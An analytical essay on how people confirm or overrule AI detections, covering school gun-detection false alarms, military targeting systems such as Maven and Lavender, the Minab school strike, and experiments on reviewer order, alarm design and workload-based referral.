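The district's timeline begins with the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, its executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department employee who works with schools had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. He called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police drew their guns,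 handcuffed Allen, searched him and found the Doritos bag.

The inspector general reported on the case the following month. Investigators found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip, and not to the bag itself. They also looked at why the cancellation hadn't stopped the police.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused the video to enlarge the image. The investigators concluded that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed that message only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff, and spoken to police, who told her that officers had already cleared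 the school grounds.

The principal had in effect reviewed the image again, without knowing that three other people had already rejected it. Under the district's protocol, she had no part in that decision, but she received the image and was free to call an officer. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent described human verification as a step before police respond. That was true of the official process, but the principal's call bypassed it.

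Information also got lost within the police department. One of its employees had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal contacted the resource officer, but the precinct still sent armed officers. By the district's account, the alert began as a picture of a possible gun and became a report of a person with a weapon. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

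The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching on the software, but the investigators couldn't confirm this because they received no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training. They recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

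The inspector general also looked into the Allen family's suspicion that the software was biased against Black students and found no evidence of bias. According to The Banner, the reasoning was that the software analyzes objects and doesn't factor in race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because a detector can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input, for instance if it performs poorly when there is little contrast between a dark object and dark skin. A stronger test would compare how often the software raised false alarms for students of different races, relative to how often the cameras recorded them.

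### What the students allege

On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, the safety director and police officers. Their claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* gives the fullest summary of the complaint and reports that no court has ruled on it.

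The students allege that the principal took a screenshot of Allen holding the bag and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to police, and that officers left at 7:21. Their lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the principal overrode the cancellation, which would mean she rejected her colleagues' judgment. The inspector general found that she hadn't seen the cancellation, in which case she was acting on an alert that she thought was still open.

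The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. It's hard to know whether looking would have stopped them, since the company's reviewers had seen a gun in the image and the district's reviewers had not.

According to the complaint, the software gave the alert a confidence score of 90 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the district's alerts required a call to the police, so the score is unlikely to have meant a 90 percent chance of a gun, unless very few alerts scored that high. A recipient could easily take it that way, however.

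The students say that police handcuffed and searched all four of them, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that officers detained four and searched one. The CBS report also places the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the district's timeline. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes a remark the students attribute to a departing officer: "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

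The students want damages and a court order to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. Omnilert apologised for what happened to them, but pointed out that the district's staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes and said "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district declined to comment on the lawsuit. It still uses the software in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*.

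### A clarinet that the reviewers passed

District staff caught the company reviewers' mistake at Kenwood, but nobody seems to have caught the one at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, before the school locked down. ZeroEyes' software flagged a student carrying a clarinet, and the school went into a code red lockdown while administrators and police responded. ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or police, but Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this step "apparently failed".

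The analysts may not have been certain that they were looking at a gun. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like one. If analysts have instructions to forward anything that could be a gun, they may forward such an image even if they doubt that it shows one. The mistake would then come partly from a low threshold for forwarding images, and raising that threshold would increase the company's risk of dismissing a real gun.

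Omnilert defends a low threshold by arguing that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That argument is reasonable for software whose alarms go to a careful reviewer, but weaker for the last reviewer before the police, because a false alarm she passes on can lead officers to confront children with guns drawn. If a company sets a low threshold for both the software and the reviewer, the school or the police have to find out whether the gun is real.

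ZeroEyes has released little data about its accuracy. Seminole County's school district, which includes Lawton Chiles, pays $250,000 for the service and described it to reporters as an effective deterrent. But the district gave no figures on confirmed threats, so parents can't tell whether the clarinet alert was a rare mistake.

### Threats that no reviewer saw

More careful reviewers might have prevented the Florida lockdown, but they could have done nothing about the shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025. Omnilert's software raised no alarm, so reviewers had no image to judge.

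According to Undark, 17-year-old Solomon Henderson went into a restroom, posted photos on social media and reportedly began a livestream. He then walked to the cafeteria and fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another before shooting himself. Even if a system had alerted police within five seconds, they could hardly have arrived before the last shot. To be of much use, the software would have had to detect the gun before he reached the cafeteria.

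Omnilert said that no camera running its software had a view of the gun, but another camera may have had one. The company acknowledged that there were cameras at the location, and it has since recommended that schools enable the software on every eligible camera. If a camera without the software had a view of the gun, the school could have avoided the gap by running the software on more cameras, but if the gun was hidden, no camera software would have found it. The school had no traditional metal detectors, and critics of its security, including a former school board member, argue that these would probably have detected the gun.

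Walk-through scanners are meant to find hidden weapons, and their reviewers also depend on the machine's alarms. Guards search the people the scanner flags and wave the others through. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a knife in his backpack through a school scanner without setting off an alarm for the guards to check, and later used it in a stabbing at the school. The FTC cited the stabbing in its case against Evolv.

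The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised its scanners' ability to detect weapons reliably. Such claims can affect human review, since a school that believes the scanner will catch every knife has little reason to search anyone it hasn't flagged. The two sides settled in November 2024, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement restricted Evolv's claims and required the company to let schools cancel their contracts.

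Evolv's scanners do find some weapons. In January 2025, police arrested a student at another school after staff found a loaded gun in his backpack. But the Utica district removed the scanners from the high school and installed traditional metal detectors. The victim of the stabbing sued the city, the school district and Evolv.

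## What has human confirmation meant in military targeting?

American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to confirm each target. The Pentagon's January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Depending on the weapon, the required judgment could mean approving every shot or only switching on a defensive system that then fires by itself.

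The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets, although the weapon may find, identify and rank them first.

Decision-support software arguably falls outside these rules because it recommends targets but fires nothing, and the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. On this reading, the directive sets no conditions on the software's error rate or on how long an officer looks at a recommendation. The opposing argument is that the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions cueing and prioritising targets, which is much of what Maven does. Even if the directive applies, its main requirement would be that a person select the target, and an officer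 who accepts a recommendation after a few seconds has arguably done that. The law of armed conflict goes further by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision-support systems and asks states to train the people who use or approve them well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It isn't binding, and it doesn't specify how long a review should take or what evidence the reviewer should see.

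In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States and several allies proposed in 2023 that states take measures to reduce automation bias in operators. A treaty might still leave out systems like Maven. The definition under discussion covers only systems that both select and strike a target, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. States met in November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiations.

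### Vincennes and Patriot

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported that it was descending, and one had read a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

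The investigators thought the operator might have picked up the military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment reading signals from that area after the airliner took off. Once the crew heard "F-14", some of them interpreted later data to fit, which the report called "scenario fulfillment". An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

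Aegis had the right data, but the crew labelled the aircraft wrongly. The system hadn't labelled it harmless, so this wasn't a simple case of algorithm aversion. The display made the mistake easier to make, because operators had to compare successive altitude figures to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended further work on the displays.

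In 2003, crews of the Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were defending themselves. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

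The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were far too broad, covering types from around the world instead of only those Iraq might have used. The Tornado's identification equipment didn't answer the battery's signal, and the battery lacked communications links that might have let another unit correct the mistake. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide. The board said that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

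The US Defense Science Board also found in 2005 that operators had been trained to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view of so many batteries, even a very low false alarm rate could lead to a shooting. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) adds that before the second shooting, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so that order was enough for it to fire.

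Telling crews to trust the machine more might have helped on the Vincennes, but it would have made the Patriot crews' mistake more likely. The Vincennes crew needed to recheck the altitude data, while the Patriot crews needed either another source of identification or more time.

### Twenty seconds for a name

Identifying people from records can leave a reviewer even less to check. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's report on Lavender, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers described software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was a man.

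The officers said the army began using Lavender's lists widely after staff checked several hundred of the people it marked and found that 90 percent had been marked correctly. That figure is a positive predictive value, which does not measure how many militants the system missed. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. According to Abraham, the mistakes included police officers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used his old phone. Checking the person's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a policeman. One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each person could have gone through the entire list in about 206 hours.

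The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who might be a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The Washington Post's *Israel built an ‘AI factory’ for war* (2024) presented a more favourable official account alongside criticism from former soldiers. An intelligence official said an officer had to sign off on every recommendation, and the army maintained that its tools had made the process more accurate.

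This account conflicts with the claim that the machine's list was in practice an order to kill, but it doesn't directly contradict the 20-second figure, because an officer can sign within that time. The rules may have required an independent examination that some units didn't carry out. Participants in the Israeli experiments were reluctant to approve strikes based on AI, but the experiments can't establish how officers behaved during the war. Records of how long each review took, which sources the analyst opened and how many recommendations officers rejected would be much better evidence than either side has published.

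### Maven as a planning system

Besides marking vehicles in images, the American Maven Smart System can suggest targets and help staff choose munitions and estimate fuel, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. It also takes in document summaries from language models such as Anthropic's Claude. A wrong target can therefore reach a planner through Maven even if the image-recognition software has made no mistake.

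In other cases, recognising the object is only part of the question. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) links this detection to a strike that killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press.

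The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review it opened after NPR investigated. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the software was right about the vehicle but the attack was a mistake.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), comes from officials who described the Pentagon's unreleased investigation to Bloomberg.

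Bloomberg puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 students, 26 teachers and one teacher's unborn child (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). Drop Site News also reports at least 156 deaths, 120 of them children (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). Iranian state media give 168 (PressTV, *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre*, 2026), and an earlier Bloomberg report estimated nearly 200.

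The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian account of the investigation.

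In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility in 2026.

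The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* says this imagery didn't show the school. But a picture from about 2019 should have shown the walls and football pitch that commercial satellites had already photographed. Unless the image was unusually poor or older than reported, its age alone can't explain the mistake.

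Before the war, planners entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The proposal then went through further stages of review, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, in an explainer on Bloomberg's findings, says confidence in the site's military classification remained high throughout.

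Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning from Maven as evidence that the intelligence was sound, which would make sense only if the software checked for this kind of error. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. The new functions have already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

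Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site either. The Pentagon had cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, leaving only one of the team's ten people at Central Command. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory. The officials didn't know whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

The public accounts don't show how Maven came to recommend the site for the first day or what evidence each reviewer opened. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have requested a computer comparison of old and new images, but it was unclear whether anyone had. No evidence has emerged that software decided on the strike by itself.

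In September, a UN fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab school strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

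Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to submit the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way.

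### Five reviewers and one record

Suppose a database lists 1,000 buildings as military, but 20 of them are now civilian, and five reviewers check each target. If each reviewer independently catches half of the mistakes that reach her, the number of civilian buildings on the list falls, on average, from 20 to 10 after the first review and to fewer than one after the fifth. But if each reviewer only confirms that the database lists the building as military, all 20 stay on the list, no matter how many reviewers are added.

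A reviewer's approval is evidence that a building is military only if she is more likely to approve a real base than a school. If she sees only the record, which reads "IRGC facility" in both cases, she is equally likely to approve either. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds of a mistake in this example stay at 20 to 980 even after five such approvals, though the signatures may make a commander more confident.

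The reviewer can still catch other problems. A lawyer may object to the expected civilian deaths, and a weapons specialist may notice that the coordinates don't match the building. Albergotti's sources said the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school, so the lawyers may have applied the law correctly to a false description of the site.

Some checks that look independent may not be. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times, it holds both the military's no-strike lists and its target lists. A planner who checks a building against the no-strike list could therefore be consulting the same database that wrongly describes the building as military. Maven, which combines more than 150 data inputs, may have the same problem. If several inputs repeat the old classification, their agreement is little evidence that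 the classification is correct.

An independent check needs evidence that could differ depending on whether the building is a school or a base, such as a recent satellite image, the school's website or the 2019 note. A person who opened any of these might still make a mistake, but she could discover that the record was wrong.

### Bad data or too little time?

Albergotti's sources blamed intelligence staff for failing to recognise the changes at the site or enter them in the database. The school was a fixed target of a kind the military had catalogued long before the war. Albergotti argues that AI might even have prevented the strike, since a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

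The history of the site supports much of this. Analysts had years to correct the record, and several reviews without wartime deadlines left it unchanged. The database was also a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and an effort that began in 2017 to update several thousand targets in North Korea took more than a year. The more automated system meant to replace MIDB is years behind schedule.

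Bloomberg's account, published six months after Albergotti's, puts more emphasis on speed. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes. A reviewer who had to see 1,000 targets in three days, working around the clock, would have had just over four minutes for each. Comparing old and new imagery, searching public sources and resolving a disagreement could easily take longer.

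That deadline didn't come from Maven. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished pre-planned targets from those commanders must strike during combat. The United States chose when to begin this operation, so it could have allowed more time. But software that prepares a thousand targets quickly makes such a deadline look feasible even if the people reviewing the targets can't keep up.

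The two explanations are compatible, since the stale record explains why the school was a candidate, while the pace, the staff cuts and the misplaced reliance on Maven help explain why nobody ruled it out. The evidence for the data failure is stronger, because the classification was wrong before Maven had any part in the strike. It is less clear that a slower process would have saved the school. Earlier reviewers had more time and still left the record unchanged, though a routine civilian-harm review might have brought in someone who looked beyond the database.

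### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

One strike can't show whether AI-assisted targeting generally causes more civilian deaths. In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept published an analysis of Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis compares the two years before its introduction with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

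| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The third row is derived from the first two. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike.

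The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence that targeting became less accurate. If the underlying share had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, chance would produce a difference of this size roughly a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike are even less certain, because a few strikes with many victims can change the average.

Maven could have caused the increase in strikes, since the military introduced it partly to find more targets and process them faster. If it did, total civilian deaths could rise even if each strike remained equally accurate. But the rules for strikes also changed in 2017, when the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and relaxed a requirement for near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. The Pentagon also let lower-level commanders authorise strikes, according to *Why US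 airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026).

The administration made the declaration in March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes months under the looser rules. Separate figures for the periods before March, between March and December, and after December would help distinguish the effects of the rules from those of Maven. A comparison with similar operations that didn't use Maven would help more, but the published analysis doesn't include one, and the military hasn't disclosed which of the 153 strikes used the software.

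The casualty counts are uncertain too. Airwars relies heavily on local reports and grades their reliability. Its page *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers almost 19 years, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from better-supported reports, whereas American forces had confirmed five. The analysis counts at least 104 deaths in its two periods, which total four years. That is more than the lower estimate for all 19 years, so the analysis seems to include reports that Airwars considers weaker. The increase could still be real, but including weaker reports could distort it if reporting improved or the share of doubtful claims changed between the two periods.

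The figures don't support the claim that Maven made the campaign in Somalia safer for civilians. They also don't establish that it made individual strikes less accurate, and other factors contributed, according to the investigation. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its quoted statement includes no casualty data. The article contains no response from the Pentagon.

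The military has given conflicting answers about AI's role in other strikes as well. In 2024, a senior American official said AI had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq that February. One of those strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had played a role. A spokesperson for the military operation told Airwars and The Independent that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI use at any point in the targeting process.

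## Which ways of arranging the confirmation work better?

The reviewers who approved the Minab school as a target all started from a classification already in the database. A different arrangement might have required them to form their own view first, given them evidence from another source, or allowed them more time. Researchers have tested such changes, though mostly on tasks much simpler than targeting.

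### Judging before the label appears

People who record their own answer before seeing the machine's should be harder to mislead. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with logic puzzles in which people chose a medicine for a sick alien. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an inferior one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one the other 20 percent. In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants saw the recommendation at once, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. On-screen timers put about half of the participants under time pressure.

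| | Accuracy | Bad advice followed | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timers, advice first | 74% | 59% | 41 seconds |
| Timers, own answer first | 76% | 44% | 55 seconds |
| No timers, advice first | 77% | 41% | 76 seconds |
| No timers, own answer first | 79% | 36% | 79 seconds |

Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed bad advice significantly less often but took a third longer over each puzzle. An operator who slowed down that much would get through 65 cases an hour instead of 88. Accuracy was about the same whether people answered before or after seeing the advice. People who reject the AI's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one, and those who have already committed to an answer may also reject good advice.

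Removing the timers made more difference than changing the order, and without timers the gap between the two orders was not statistically significant. Time pressure may also have lasting effects. In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked with and without timers in turn, and those who had been under time pressure stayed fast after the timers were gone.

The radiology study by Fogliato and colleagues is a better guide to how professionals behave. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-ray images of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the image, and eight saw them only after recording a diagnosis. For the findings on which radiologists rarely disagree, those who diagnosed first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for those who saw its answers immediately. When the AI was right, those who diagnosed first were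 right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the others. Both differences are small relative to their margins of error.

The radiologists who diagnosed first hardly used the AI afterward. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and about 5 percent of the answers that disagreed with the AI. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but the estimates are so imprecise that diagnosing first could in fact take a minute longer.

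Other results are also mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* cites two studies in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice and one that found no difference in accuracy. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that radiologists looking for nodules on chest scans read faster when they saw the computer's marks from the start, and often did only minimally worse. Answering first therefore seems worth the time mainly where accepting a wrong label does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

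### Plain alarms, graded alarms and hidden images

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) compared three forms of advice at a simulated metro checkpoint. A plain alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the software was less certain. An automated decision hid every image that the software judged safe, so participants checked only the rest. The study had only 18 students, six at each level of software reliability. Each student had 100 images with each form of advice and nine seconds per image. Thirty percent of the images contained a forbidden item such as a knife or a gun.

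| Software reliability | d′ of software alone | d′ of students with plain alarm | Threats hidden by automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 | 9 of 30 |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 | 6 of 30 |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 | 3 of 30 |

With the graded alarm, sensitivity was highest at 80 percent reliability. At 90 percent it was only 1.87, well below that of the software alone. The plain and graded alarms differed significantly only at 90 percent (p = 0.003). Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable software, but they had no significant advantage at lower reliability levels in the experiment.

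The settings used in the experiment don't support Zhou's suggestion that the extra grades lose their value when the software is nearly always right. At 90 percent reliability, 22 percent of the images marked "Possible safe" contained a threat, compared with 2 percent of those marked "Safe". The software was expected to make ten mistakes per 100 images, and six of those were among the 16 images with the less certain messages. A student who looked hardest at those 16 would have had a good chance of beating the software. The extra messages may have confused people, as Zhou also suggests, but in a group of six, one or two bad sessions could produce much of the drop.

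The sample size is also unclear. Zhou recruited 21 students and excluded one for doing worse than the software, which leaves 20 rather than 18. That exclusion also makes people look better compared with the software. Zhou left the automated decision out of the d′ analysis because participants saw only some of the images, so the recommendation to use automated decisions with reliable software depends largely on ratings of trust.

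Showing the software's uncertainty can also change which mistakes people make without making them more accurate. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), soldiers in virtual reality decided from a figure's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy. The software drew a box around him, either alone or with a bar or a row of dots showing how likely he was to be an enemy. Among the 29 soldiers in the analysis, there was little evidence that the bar or the dots changed the overall error rate. But when the figure was far away and wore an unmistakable pattern, about 33 percent of "enemy" answers were wrong with the dots, compared with 18 percent with the box alone. Mistaking a friend for an enemy is the more dangerous error, though the margins of error for these two figures overlap.

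In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment. This would stop a high score from discouraging scrutiny, but the analyst would still see the software's recommendation before making that judgment and could be swayed by it.

### Referring cases according to workload

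The machine can send the person only the cases where her judgment is most likely to help, instead of every item or every alarm. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) shows how to choose those cases when her accuracy falls as her workload rises.

For each object, the method needs the machine's estimate of the probability p that it is hostile, which has to be calibrated for the prevalence at hand. The other inputs are the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a referral, along with the person's hit rate H(w) and false alarm rate F(w) when she has w objects to judge in a fixed time. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs for one object are:

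machine decides: the smaller of p × miss cost and (1 − p) × false alarm cost

person decides: referral cost + p × [1 − H(w)] × miss cost + (1 − p) × F(w) × false alarm cost

The machine picks the label with the lower expected cost, so its cost is the smaller of the two. The first line minus the second is the expected saving from referring the object. For each possible workload w, the software ranks the objects by this saving and adds up the savings of the top w. It then refers the set with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this minimises the expected cost under their assumptions.

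In their experiment, a miss cost 12 points, a false alarm cost 8 and a referral cost nothing. Participants' accuracy roughly matched a simple model in which a person has time to judge ten objects in two minutes, with a hit rate of 87 percent and a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent. Any further objects get random labels, so with 15 objects the hit rate falls to 75 percent and the false alarm rate rises to 20 percent. Under that model, the expected costs are:

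| Probability that the object is hostile | Machine decides | Person decides, 10 objects | Person decides, 15 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.65 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 0.84 | 2.16 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 1.50 | 2.97 |

Referring a doubtful object to a person greatly reduces the expected loss, whether she has ten objects or 15. Referring an object that is probably harmless reduces the loss slightly when she has ten objects but increases it when she has 15. Referring an object that is almost certainly hostile increases the loss in both cases, because she would miss at least 13 percent of such threats.

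The method as it stands is therefore unsuitable wherever a person must approve every attack, because the machine would label the most obvious targets hostile by itself. An organisation could require a person to review every hostile label and use the method only for the other objects, but those reviews alone might overload the reviewer.

Kaza and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with workload by putting 28 people at a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on an object to see details such as its speed and altitude, then followed a decision tree to label it hostile or non-hostile. Each person did 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. The analysis left out ten people who completed less than 55 percent of the tasks. Heavy workloads probably affected these people most, so the results from the remaining 18 may overstate how well a typical operator would perform.

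A second experiment tested the referral method with 15 other people, one of whom the researchers excluded for completing too few tasks. The machine, which had a hit rate of 81 percent and a false alarm rate of 18 percent, first analysed 12 batches of 30 objects. The new method rarely referred more than nine objects from a batch, while the comparison policy referred seven at random. The new method led to lower costs, with a p-value of about one in a trillion. In separate computer simulations, it cut costs by at least 15 percent compared with random referral.

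That p-value overstates how well the result would generalise. Everyone worked on the same 12 batches, and the machine's decisions on the objects it kept were the same for every participant, so the test can't show how much the saving would vary on new batches. Random referral is also a weak baseline. In the simulations, referring a fixed number of well-chosen objects did almost as well as varying the number, so most of the benefit may come from choosing the right objects. A more demanding trial would compare the method with referring the objects the machine is least certain about.

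### Letting the machine clear items alone

The referral method also lets the machine clear objects without human review if they are unlikely to be hostile. In the example, it would clear objects with a probability of being hostile below about 3 percent when the person has ten objects to review, and below about 15 percent when she has 15. A busier reviewer makes more mistakes, so the method leaves more decisions to the machine, including decisions about more of the real threats.

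At the highest reliability in Zhou's simulation, the automated decision hid three of the 30 threats, so even a participant who judged every remaining image correctly would have had a hit rate of 90 percent.

When threats are rare, automatic clearing saves a lot of work, but its misses are very hard to find. In the earlier example of 100,000 items with 100 threats, the machine would clear 94,910 items, including five threats. Reviewing a random 1 percent of the cleared items would mean checking 949 of them, with only about a 5 percent chance of finding any of the five threats. Covert tests with known threats, like those suggested for the Baltimore scanners, would reveal much more about what the machine misses.

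Clearing also changes the mix of cases that reach people. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when AI sorts mammograms by risk, the remaining images contain a higher proportion of cancers, which may lead radiologists to change their threshold without realising it.

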